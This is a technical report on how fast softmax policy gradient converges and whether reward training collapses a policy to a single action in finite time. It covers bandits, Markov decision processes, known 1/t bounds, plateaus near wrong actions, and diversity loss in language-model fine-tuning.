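# Convergence rates of softmax policy gradient, and whether training collapses a policy in finite time

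## What does it mean for reward training to collapse a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's policy so that high-reward actions become more likely. The policy, written π, assigns a probability to each available action. Policy gradient methods, a widely used family of these algorithms, change the policy in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

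A recurring worry about reward training is that it narrows the policy until one action has nearly all the probability, which is usually called collapse. Whether a finite amount of training collapses a policy depends on the definition of collapse and on how the policy represents its probabilities.

### Policies, logits and the simplex

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions whose average rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy here is three probabilities that sum to one, such as (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.68. The set of all such triples is the simplex, which for three actions is a filled triangle. Its corners are the deterministic policies (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A face is the set of policies that use only a given subset of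 the actions, so the side between the first two corners contains every policy that never takes action three.

Training usually adjusts a real-valued score for each action, the logit θ(a), rather than the probabilities themselves. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: π(a) = exp θ(a) divided by the sum of exp θ over all actions. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), with an expected reward of about 0.894. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the policy, so only the differences between them matter.

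A problem like this one, with a single situation and a fixed average reward for each action, is called a bandit. The gap Δ is the best average reward minus the next best, here 0.1. A policy's suboptimality is the best achievable expected reward minus its own, about 0.106 for the softmax policy above.

A Markov decision process models problems with several situations, called states, where the chosen action influences which state comes next. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ below one that shrinks later rewards. Suppose a delivery robot can turn left, turn right or wait at each of two junctions. It receives a reward of 1 only if it turns right at the first and left at the second, and any other choice ends the trip with no reward. Its policy is now two triples of probabilities, one per junction. If p is the probability of the correct turn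 at the first junction and q at the second, the value of the policy is γpq.

### Why the optimum lies at a corner

The general argument for collapse is that the expected reward in a bandit, J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a), is linear in the action probabilities. Moving probability ε from action b to action a changes J by ε(r(a) − r(b)), regardless of the rest of the policy. Moving probability from an inferior action to the best one therefore always raises J, so the maximum is at the corner of the probability simplex where the best action has probability 1. If several actions tie for best, every policy on the face spanned by those actions is a maximum.

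J is plain expected reward, so it has no term that favors spreading probability across actions. A deterministic policy that always takes the second action yields 0.9, and so does a mixed policy that takes the first action with probability 8/9 and the third with probability 1/9. Adding an entropy bonus, or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, changes the objective and moves its optimum into the interior of the simplex.

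With several states, the value need not be linear in the whole policy. The robot's value γpq is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p, but it is not even concave in both together. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that such non-concavity can occur, and Bhandari and Russo (2019) point out in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that linearity remains at each single state. That is enough to ensure that a deterministic policy is always among the optima. By a classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, one such policy is optimal from every starting state. As Cen and Chi (2023) recall in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, it takes the action with the highest long-run value in each state.

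*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) gives the same proof for a language model's choice of its next word, and concludes that optimising the reward without regularisation "inevitably leads to deterministic policies". The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it locates the maximum without showing how close a training run gets to it in a given number of steps.

### Why a softmax never arrives

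The exponential of any real number is positive, so a softmax with finite logits gives every action a positive probability and cannot express the corner that maximises J. Agarwal and colleagues describe the optimum as attainable only by sending the logits to infinity. Bhandari and Russo write that, outside degenerate cases, the softmax problem "has no optimal solution" and no point where the gradient is zero.

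The update rule shows why no finite run can escape this. For a bandit, exact policy gradient (the version that uses the true gradient and not an estimate from samples) changes each logit by

η · π(a) · (r(a) − J(π)),

where η is the step size. At the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), with η = 0.4, the first logit rises by about 0.028, the third falls by about 0.029, and the second barely moves. With rewards between 0 and 1, no logit can ever move by more than η in a step. After any finite number of steps the logits are still finite, and every action still has some probability. (A computer may eventually round a tiny probability to zero, but that is a fact about its number format.)

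If the other two actions have equal logits, the best action has a probability of 0.99 when its logit is 5.3 higher than theirs, 0.999 when it is 7.6 higher, and 0.999999 when it is 14.5 higher. Each tenfold reduction in the other actions' combined probability requires widening this gap by about 2.3, and a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap.

### Collapse with a threshold

Exact collapse means that one action has all the probability. Finite training with a softmax can't produce this for any reward function or training budget, so practical collapse is the more useful notion. It means that one action has at least 1 − δ of the probability, for a stated small δ. The right δ depends on how many times the policy will be sampled. At δ = 0.01, a hundred draws can still have a 63% chance of including some other action, compared with about one in ten thousand at δ = 0.000001.

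The definition says "one action", which need not be the best one. This is the first reason why the common measures of collapse can disagree. Four of them recur in the literature:

- 1 − π(best), the probability that the policy still gives to actions other than the best.
- Entropy, the average of minus log probability under the policy, which is zero for a deterministic policy.
- Suboptimality, in units of reward.
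- KL divergence from the start, the average under the trained policy of log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the policy before training.

Suppose training starts from the policy (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), with the same three rewards as before. The table gives the four measures, using natural logarithms, for the starting policy and for three policies that training might produce.

| Policy | 1 − π(best) | Entropy | Suboptimality | KL from the start |
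|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Mostly action one (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 2.85 |
| Mostly action two (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.107 | 0.05 |
| Split (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.505 | 0.74 | 0.059 | 0.82 |

The two concentrated policies have the same entropy but lie at opposite ends of the scale on 1 − π(best). The policy that favours action two has collapsed at δ = 0.02, yet its KL is close to zero because it started close to always choosing that action. Even exact collapse onto action two would give a KL of only 0.105, so a small KL does not show that a policy is diverse when the starting policy had little diversity. From a uniform start, KL equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy, so KL and entropy carry the same information. The split policy has the highest entropy of the four and still earns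 more than the policy that settled on action two.

Convergence theorems, including those of Mei and colleagues, usually bound suboptimality and leave the probabilities implicit. Each unit of probability on actions other than the best one adds at least Δ to the suboptimality, so 1 − π(best) is at most the suboptimality divided by Δ. In the example, a suboptimality of 0.01 guarantees that the best action has probability at least 0.9. A policy can still have almost optimal reward while being far from a corner, because if the second reward were 0.999, the gap would be 0.001 and the same suboptimality would guarantee nothing about π(best).

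### Where a language model fits

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes in the prompt and the text so far and produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes two ways to treat this as a decision problem. In the token-level view, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. In the bandit view, the whole response is a single action with a single reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that the bandit view works because in practice the reward comes only at the end of the response, and appending a token changes the text in a fully predictable way, so the problem reduces to a prompt, a response and a score.

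Each prompt then defines its own bandit, whose actions are all the responses the model could give. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it stays positive as long as the logits are finite. Because of this product, a model can meet the threshold for practical collapse at every token and still be far from it over whole responses. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only 13%. For the response to have a probability of 99%, its token probabilities must average about 0.99995.

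### How the fine-tuning literature states the worry

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the problem "distribution collapse". They treat whole sequences as actions, and observe that maximizing expected reward uses a language model to choose the best sequence, whereas a generative model should capture a diverse distribution. The optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or on several if they tie. They distinguish this problem from poor exploration and from a flawed reward. Perfect exploration would not help, because the optimum is the same even if training samples every sequence equally often. A perfect reward would not help either, because one may not want a model that produces only the single best text. They concede that a user might want this for tasks such as translation, but reply that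 the full distribution still has uses, such as measuring the model's uncertainty.

This is right as a claim about the optimum. But Korbak and colleagues also write that maximising the objective "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse", and linearity alone does not establish that for a run of finite length. Their evidence from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation shows lower fluency and diversity, as measured by perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model), entropy and the frequency of repetitions. A policy can narrow in this way and still be far from any corner.

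Falling entropy is ambiguous for another reason too. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider rewards that are 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and split the entropy for a prompt into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(correct) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong).

Here ρ is the model's accuracy, h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome (at most log 2), and the other two entropies measure the spread among correct and among wrong responses. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, which trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, the spread among wrong responses was usually several times larger. Suppose the spread stays at 40 among wrong responses and 10 among correct ones while accuracy rises from 20% to 80%. Total entropy drops from 34.5 to 16.5, even though the model has lost no correct answers. They recommend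 monitoring the entropy among correct responses instead.

Later statements of the worry differ a good deal in strength. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) claims only that optimising expected reward "often" concentrates a model on a small set of high-reward responses and suppresses equally valid ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) holds that diversity declines continuously without a KL term. This describes only the direction of change, since diversity can fall at every step and still be large when training stops.

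*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, and does make an argument about training. It studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps, and shows that for two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate p(i)A(i) − p(j)A(j), where A is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. It argues that once one outcome becomes more probable than the others, the logarithm of its probability ratio to each of them grows linearly, so the ratio grows exponentially and collapse is inevitable.

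The formula is correct, but it does not imply exponential convergence, because the leading outcome's advantage over the average reward shrinks to zero as its probability approaches 1. With two outcomes worth 1 and 0, and probability p on the first, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows at a relative rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at the midpoint and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. The ratio therefore grows by at most 2 per unit of time, which is linear growth. The policy still approaches p = 1 in the limit, but going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about eight times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.99.

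## How fast does exact policy gradient approach the best action?

The slowdown near p = 1 also occurs with more than two actions. The gradient of a softmax policy shrinks near every corner of the simplex, which limits how quickly exact policy gradient can approach the best action.

### Why the gradient vanishes at every corner

Raising one logit raises the probability of its own action and lowers all the others. The derivative of π(b) with respect to θ(a) is π(a)(1 − π(a)) if b is the same action as a, and −π(a)π(b) if it is a different one. To find the effect on the expected reward J, multiply each derivative by r(b) and add them up. The sum has one term π(a)r(a), and the rest of it comes to −π(a)J, which gives the gradient behind the update rule above:

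∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − J).

Now suppose that action c has all the probability. Every other action has π(a) = 0, so its component of the gradient is zero. The component for c is also zero, because J equals r(c). The gradient therefore vanishes whether c is the best action or the worst.

The gradient is also small near a corner. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that gives the worst action 98% of the probability could still gain 0.88 in expected reward, but its gradient is less than a tenth as long as that of the uniform policy, which could gain only 0.33.

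### Two actions, solved exactly

With only two actions and very small steps, we can solve for the whole path of training. (This derivation is original to this report.) Let p be the probability of the better action, Δ the gap between the two rewards, and t the time, defined as the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With rewards of 1 and 0 it grows at the rate 2p(1 − p), as above, and with a gap of Δ it grows at 2Δp(1 − p). When that difference grows by a small amount, p grows by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two rates gives

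dp/dt = 2Δ · p² · (1 − p)².

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. Close to a corner the logits barely move, and whatever movement remains barely changes the probabilities. With only one such factor, 1 − p would shrink exponentially. With two, integration from a start at p = 0.5 gives

1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 log(p/(1 − p)) = 2Δt.

When p is near 1, the first term dominates, so 1 − p is about 1/(2Δt). The table shows the solution for Δ = 1, where 1 − p equals the suboptimality.

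| Time t | p | Difference between logits | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 6.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.325 |
| 54 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.056 |
| 506 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0079 |
| 5,009 | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0010 |

Each additional nine in p takes about ten times as long as the one before. Under linear convergence, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, each nine would take the same number of steps. The difference between the logits keeps growing, but only roughly as log(2Δt).

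Entropy falls slightly more slowly than 1 − p. When p is close to 1, entropy is approximately (1 − p)(1 + log(1/(1 − p))), so it decays like (log t)/t. Between t = 54 and t = 506, 1 − p falls by a factor of 10 and entropy by a factor of about 7.

For any other gap Δ, the times are these values divided by Δ. With Δ = 0.1, p reaches 0.99 at t = 541. But the suboptimality, Δ(1 − p), is about 1/(2t) late in training whatever the gap is. With a smaller gap, p approaches 1 more slowly, but each choice of the worse action loses less reward, and the two effects cancel.

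The solution is also symmetric around p = 0.5, so a run that starts at p = 0.01 takes 54 units of time to reach p = 0.5.

Walton (2020) gives the nearest published argument in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, which treats K actions in continuous time. Walton bounds the suboptimality by roughly K²/t for a uniform start and a learning rate of 1. For two actions that is 4/t, eight times the true value at large t, 1/(2t). If the suboptimality falls like 1/t, the total reward lost grows like log t, which is very slow but has no upper limit.

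### A bound on the gradient for any number of actions

With more actions there is usually no formula for the path, so a proof has to bound the speed instead. The well-known guarantees for gradient ascent on concave functions don't apply, because J is linear in the probabilities but not concave in the logits. Mei and colleagues show this with the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and two sets of logits, (0, 0, 0) and (log 9, log 16, log 25). The two policies' expected rewards average 0.5923, while the logits halfway between them give 0.5917. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than the average of its values at the ends.

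Their substitute is a Łojasiewicz inequality. Inequalities of this kind, which go back to work by Łojasiewicz in 1963, say that the gradient must be long as long as there is much left to gain. For a softmax bandit with a single best action it reads

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(best) · (r(best) − J),

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. The proof takes one line. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, and the right-hand side is exactly the component for the best action.

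For the three-action example, the inequality gives these values:

| Policy | Suboptimality | Length of gradient | Lower bound from the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.111 |
| Mostly action one (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Mostly action two (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Mostly action three (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.883 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

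The three concentrated policies have gradients of similar length, although the last has almost ninety times as much reward left to gain as the first. This is consistent with the inequality because it includes the factor π(best), which is tiny in the last two rows. Mei and colleagues call the inequality "non-uniform" because this factor changes with the policy.

The factor is necessary, as the paper's counterexample shows. The rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the policy is (2ε, 1/2 − 2ε, 1/2) for a small number ε. The suboptimality is 1 − 2ε, which is nearly 1, but the gradient has a length of at most 3ε. Any lower bound of this form must therefore shrink with the probability of the best action.

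### The 1/t guarantee

To turn the inequality into a rate, we also need to know that a step of finite length doesn't overshoot. For rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that the gradient changes by at most 5/2 per unit of distance in the logits, so a step with η = 2/5 raises J by at least one fifth of the gradient's squared length.

Write L(t) for the suboptimality at step t, where t now counts steps, and c for the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. Putting the two facts together gives

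L(t + 1) ≤ L(t) − (c²/5) · L(t)².

The gain in each step is proportional to the square of what remains. Halving the suboptimality therefore cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter, which is the same slowdown that the two-action solution has. In terms of reciprocals, 1/L grows by at least c²/5 per step, and so

L(t) ≤ 5/(c²t).

The printed theorem gives 1/(c²t), but the lemma it relies on and the version for a uniform start both include a factor of 5. The factor seems to have been left out of the theorem by mistake, and it doesn't change the rate.

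The harder part is showing that c is above zero, because otherwise the bound is useless. After any finite number of steps π(best) is still positive, but it could approach zero as training continues forever. The proof rules this out with an earlier result by Agarwal and colleagues, who showed that softmax policy gradient with a small enough constant step converges to an optimal policy, but did not show how fast. Cen and Chi's version of the theorem covers step sizes up to (1 − γ)³/8 and every state. Because π(best) tends to 1, it can be very small only during a finite early stretch, where it has a positive minimum, so c is above zero.

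The constant c is positive but has no known explicit formula in general. It depends on the rewards and the starting policy, and a bad starting policy can make it extremely small, so convergence at a rate of 1/t can still take a very long time.

From a uniform start c is known. All the probabilities are equal at first, and the best action has the largest r(a) − J, so its logit rises the most. It is then the most probable action as well as the best one, so its logit again rises the most, and the same holds at every later step. Its probability therefore never drops below its initial value of 1/K, where K is the number of actions. With c = 1/K the bound becomes

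L(t) ≤ 5K²/t.

With three actions, the bound is 45/t. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, this guarantees that the best action has a probability of at least 0.9 after 4,500 steps and at least 0.99 after 45,000 steps.

These guarantees are loose. With two actions, Δ = 0.5, a uniform start and η = 0.4, the bound guarantees p ≥ 0.99 after 4,000 steps, while the exact solution reaches it after about 270. Much of the gap comes from c, because the proof uses the best action's lowest probability over the run at every step. Walton likewise calls his own K² dependence on the number of actions "very pessimistic", since the probability of the best action tends to 1.

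### Several states

Similar reasoning works for a Markov decision process, at a considerable price in the constants. Each logit now belongs to a state and an action. Its gradient is the probability of the action, times the action's advantage (its long-run value minus the average under the policy), times a factor for how often the policy visits that state. In the version by Mei and colleagues, with a step size of (1 − γ)³/8, the suboptimality after t steps is at most

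16 · S · M² / (c² · (1 − γ)⁶ · μ_min · t).

Here S is the number of states, and c is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to the optimal action in any state at any point in training. μ is the distribution of starting states in training, and μ_min is the smallest probability it assigns to any state. M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there.

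The theorem requires μ_min to be positive. Mei and colleagues show why some condition like this is necessary, using a problem in which every state leads only back to itself. If training never starts in one of these states, it never visits that state, so the gradient for its logits is zero and the policy there never changes. They leave open whether the condition is needed when the states are properly connected.

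The many-state guarantee is weak even for a small problem. With two states and γ = 0.9, the term (1 − γ)⁶ is one millionth. Since rewards are at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 10, so a bound on the suboptimality is informative only once it drops below 10. That takes at least 6.4 million steps, even with c = 1 and the best possible μ. The theorem establishes how the error scales with t, but it is of little use for predicting how long a particular run will take.

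### Steps of any length

The proof above works only for small step sizes because it relies on the gradient changing little during each step. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) removes this restriction and proves a 1/t rate for every constant step size.

Their argument starts from an exact formula for the improvement made by a step. In a bandit, let g(a) = π(a)(r(a) − J) be the gradient component of action a. The change in expected reward after a step of size η is then a positive constant times the sum, over all pairs of actions a and b, of

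(g(a) − g(b)) · (exp(ηg(a)) − exp(ηg(b))).

The exponential is an increasing function, so both brackets have the same sign and no term is negative. A step along the exact gradient therefore never lowers the expected reward, however long the step is. This is unusual in optimisation, where too long a step commonly overshoots and worsens the objective.

For a bandit with a single best action, the bound is K(1 + 1/η)/(c²t), where η is the step size. As η grows, the factor in brackets approaches 1, leaving K/(c²t), so the bound still falls only as 1/t. The value of c also depends on η, because changing the step size changes the policy's path. With several states, Liu and colleagues replace the number of states in the earlier bound with the number of actions. With large enough steps, they also replace 1/(1 − γ)⁶ with 1/(1 − γ)³, which at γ = 0.9 reduces that factor from a million to a thousand.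 A linear rate is possible, but only if the step size grows as the gradient shrinks.

### What the lower bound rules out

An upper bound on the error doesn't exclude much faster convergence. To show that 1/t is the true rate, Mei and colleagues prove that for any step sizes up to 1, and for large enough t,

L(t) ≥ Δ²/(6t).

The proof uses a reversed Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the length of the gradient by √2/Δ times the suboptimality L. This bound holds because the best action's component is at most L, and the other components are at most the probabilities of their actions, which add up to at most L/Δ. A short gradient limits the improvement, so each update reduces L by at most a constant times L²/Δ², and 1/L therefore grows at most linearly. The condition on t is needed because this last inference requires L to be nearly the same before and after an update, which is true only once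 L is small.

For several states, the lower bound is (1 − γ)⁵(Δ*)²/(12t), where Δ* is the smallest difference in long-run value between the best action and any other action in any state. The bound applies to every Markov decision process with a positive Δ*, so plain softmax policy gradient with steps of this size cannot converge exponentially on any of them.

The two bandit bounds are far apart, with K² in one and Δ² in the other, and Mei and colleagues list closing the distance between them as an open problem. The lower bound of Liu and colleagues doesn't contain Δ, but its constant shrinks exponentially as the step size grows. For two actions and η = 0.4, it is about 0.05/t, compared with 0.0017/t from the earlier Δ² bound when Δ = 0.1.

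In continuous time, a short calculation (also original here) gives tighter bounds for the late phase of training. J increases at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The best action's gradient component is π(best)L, where L is the suboptimality. Once J exceeds the second-best reward, the components of all the other actions are negative and sum to −π(best)L, so their squares sum to at most π(best)²L². J therefore increases at a rate between π(best)²L² and 2π(best)²L². As π(best) approaches 1, this puts the suboptimality between about 1/(2t) and 1/t, regardless of the number of actions and the gap. For small discrete steps, t is again the step size times the number of steps. The factors K² and Δ² thus reflect the early part of training and the method of proof more than the final approach.

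What does a 1/t lower bound say about collapse? It adds nothing on exact collapse, which the finite logits already rule out, but it does tell us that the remaining probability can't vanish exponentially fast in the long run. For practical collapse it is a very weak obstacle. With Δ = 0.5 and t = 1,000, it requires a suboptimality of at least 0.00004. Choosing an inferior action costs at most 1, so 1 − π(best) must be at least 0.00004 too, and the theorem permits a policy that gives the best action a probability of 0.99996. (The theorem doesn't say whether 1,000 steps are "large enough". If they aren't, it permits even more.)

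The exact two-action solution falls well inside this range. With Δ = 0.5 and η = 0.4, about 0.0026 of the probability remains on the worse action after 1,000 steps from a uniform start. The policy crosses the δ = 0.01 threshold for practical collapse long before then. Reaching δ = 0.001 takes about 2,500 steps, and δ = 0.000001 takes about 2.5 million. So under a 1/t rate, whether training collapses the policy depends mainly on how small δ is.

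In a more extreme example, the rewards are 1 and 0, p starts at 0.5 and the step size η is 100. The first update moves the logits 50 apart, and 1 − p drops to about 2 × 10⁻²². The gradient is then so small that the policy would hardly change during any feasible run. The 1/t theorem of Liu and colleagues still holds here, because its lower bound applies only after some finite time, which can be enormous.

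The slow tail is also specific to the softmax. Liu and colleagues contrast softmax policy gradient with projected policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities directly and, if a step leaves the simplex, moves to the nearest point in it. Earlier work had shown that the projected method finds an exactly optimal policy in a finite number of steps, and Liu and colleagues add that it converges linearly until then. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and η = 0.4, each step adds 0.2 to p, up to a maximum of 1, so a policy that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.7, 0.9, and then exactly 1.

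## How long can training stay near a wrong action?

If training starts from a bad policy, the best action can become so improbable that training stays close to a wrong action for thousands of steps, even though the 1/t guarantee holds throughout. In some constructed problems, the number of steps is extremely large.

### How a wrong corner traps the policy

Suppose the rewards are again 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy takes action two almost every time. Exact policy gradient raises the best action's logit at the rate π(1) · (r(1) − J). Since J is near 0.9, r(1) − J is only about 0.1, and π(1) is tiny, so this logit rises very slowly.

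The logit of action two changes at the rate π(2) · (r(2) − J), where π(2) is almost 1. It rises if the average reward J is below r(2) = 0.9 and falls if J is above it. Any probability on action three lowers the average, which can give action two a positive advantage even though it isn't the best action. At the policy (0.01, 0.95, 0.04), J is 0.869, and the logit of action two rises about 22 times as fast as that of action one, so the policy moves further into the wrong corner and the best action becomes rarer. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping.

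A first-order calculation shows when the trap opens. Write Δ for the gap r(1) − r(2) and D for r(2) − r(3). Close to the corner of action two, J is about r(2) + Δπ(1) − Dπ(3). The best action's logit then rises at about Δπ(1), and the logit of action two changes at about Dπ(3) − Δπ(1). Subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which the logarithm of π(1)/π(2) changes:

2Δ · π(1) − D · π(3).

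So the best action gains on action two only if π(1)/π(3) is greater than D/(2Δ). In the example this threshold is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the best action must be more than four times as probable as the worst one. The threshold rises as the second action's reward approaches the best action's, and would be 44.5 if the second reward were 0.99.

Mei and colleagues prove a related result for any three distinct rewards. Once a run satisfies

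π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))),

it satisfies this inequality at every later step, and the best action's probability only increases from then on. Every run that converges to the optimum enters this region after finitely many steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because far from the corner of action two π(1) can also rise outside the region.

### Two similar starts, 100 steps and 7,000

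Mei and colleagues ran exact policy gradient with η = 0.4 from two starting policies that both give the worst action a probability of 0.94. From (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the policy first approaches one that always picks action two, and it takes more than 7,000 steps to move away.

Neither run gets stuck at the corner where it begins. Action three has the lowest reward, 0.1, so the average reward is always above 0.1 and the logit of action three falls from the first step. The runs differ in which action replaces it. At the start of the first run, the logit of action one rises at a rate of 0.042 and that of action two at 0.007. At the start of the second run, the rates are 0.009 and 0.038.

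The table shows the second run. Its values come from an approximate numerical solution of the update rule, not from the paper. In this solution, training escapes the wrong action after around 7,400 steps, which is consistent with the published figure.

| Step | π(1) | π(2) | π(3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.149 |
| 80 | 0.015 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.897 |
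| 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| 6,000 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.901 |

The best action's probability triples to about 0.03 in the first 40 steps, while the policy moves away from action three. It then falls for almost 2,000 steps, until π(1)/π(3) reaches 4. By then the probability is 0.004, and the recovery takes over 5,000 more steps.

This run shows why a policy can lose its diversity even when it converges slowly to the optimum. From about step 500 to about step 6,000, action two has about 99% of the probability or more, which is practical collapse at δ = 0.01, and the entropy falls as low as 0.03. The suboptimality stays near 0.1 during this period, so a bound on the rate of convergence would correctly imply that the run is far from finished. The 1/t lower bound limits how fast probability can leave the inferior actions as a group, but the policy can still concentrate on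 one of them.

### Gravity wells

In a second paper from the same year, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues show that such plateaus are common. They ran exact policy gradient 20 times, for 30,000 steps each, on six-action bandits with random rewards and random starting policies. Some runs ended with the best action's probability at 0.99 or higher, while the others stayed near wrong corners, with that probability close to zero. When they continued the experiment until every run reached 0.99, the bad starts needed many orders of magnitude more steps than the good ones. They call the wrong corners "softmax gravity wells". A single run can pass several of them, and its reward then plateaus at each one before rising again.

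To measure the delay, Mei and colleagues use a bandit in which the best action is worth b + Δ and all the others are worth b. A run has escaped once its suboptimality falls below 0.9Δ and stays there, which in this bandit means that the best action's probability stays above 0.1. No action is worse than the favourite, so self-trapping does not contribute, and the delay comes entirely from the small probability of the best action. As that probability shrinks, the measured escape time becomes inversely proportional to it.

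Their theorem makes this a lower bound. For any learning rates up to 1, there are a starting policy and a positive constant C for which the suboptimality remains at least 0.9Δ until step

C / (Δ · π₁(best)),

where π₁(best) is the best action's initial probability. The two-action solution gives the same dependence, with an escape time of about 1/(2Δπ₁(best)) in units of steps times step size. With a gap of 0.1 and an initial probability of one in a million, that is 5 million units.

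A policy can start very close to a wrong corner because it was pretrained on a slightly different task, or because the rewards changed after it had converged (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021, *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*). Noisy updates can also drive a policy there during training. Near the corner, the usual gradient estimate has almost no variance and a mean close to zero, so noise does little to move the policy out again.

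### Longer steps and a different map

A natural remedy for a small gradient is a larger step, but the theorem covers only learning rates up to 1. In a report published by NeurIPS (2020), a referee objected that the theory doesn't rule out a fix through adaptive learning rates. Mei and colleagues replied with experiments in which neither large learning rates nor normalised gradients worked well, even on simple bandits.

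The three-action example suggests why. From the starting policy (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), a single step with η = 1,000 raises the logit of action one by 8.5 and the logit of action two by 37.6. The probability of action one, the best action, falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and training would then need around a hundred billion more steps of the same size to move away from action two. Liu and colleagues proved that a long step along the gradient raises the expected reward, but here it does so by moving nearly all the probability to action two. With only two actions this can't happen, and long steps shorten the plateau.

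Mei and colleagues instead replace the softmax. Their escort transform sets

π(a) = |θ(a)|ᵐ / Σ |θ(b)|ᵐ

for an exponent m of at least 1. In the gradient, the factor π(a) then becomes π(a) to the power 1 − 1/m, apart from a factor that depends on the size of the parameters. With m = 2 this is the square root. An action with probability 0.0001 has a factor of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, so the update reacts far more strongly to rare actions. With m = 1 the factor disappears altogether.

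The convergence bound improves accordingly. For m = 1 and m ≥ 2, with step sizes that grow with the parameters, the suboptimality in a bandit is at most

9 · K^(1/m) / (c^(2 − 2/m) · t).

For m = 2 this bound is 9√K/(ct), whereas the softmax bound has c² in the denominator. For m = 1 it is 9K/t, which doesn't depend on c but has a larger factor for the number of actions. As m grows, the transform behaves more like the softmax. On a bandit with rewards 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, softmax policy gradient got stuck on a plateau and the escort versions did not, though the curves for m = 1 were less smooth because the absolute value has a kink at zero.

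The escort transform addresses the plateau, but the policy still tends to become deterministic. Unlike the softmax, the transform can represent an exactly deterministic policy, because an action whose parameter is zero has a probability of exactly zero.

### How delay compounds from state to state

In a bandit, a uniform start is enough to avoid the trap. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that this protection disappears when there are several states. They construct a Markov decision process with at most three actions per state. Training uses exact gradients, starts from a uniform policy, and begins equally often in every state. It nevertheless needs at least

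(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps before the suboptimality, averaged over all states, falls to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The number of steps is thus |S| raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the horizon. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.07 is not a demanding target.

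The process is a chain whose length is proportional to the horizon. In each main state, the policy chooses among three actions, which we can call stop, continue and gamble:

- Stop ends the episode with a reward of about 0.5.
- Continue pays nothing and leads to the next state down the chain, through an intermediate state that offers another chance to stop.
- Gamble pays about 0.5 and usually ends the episode, but with a small probability it leads two states down the chain.

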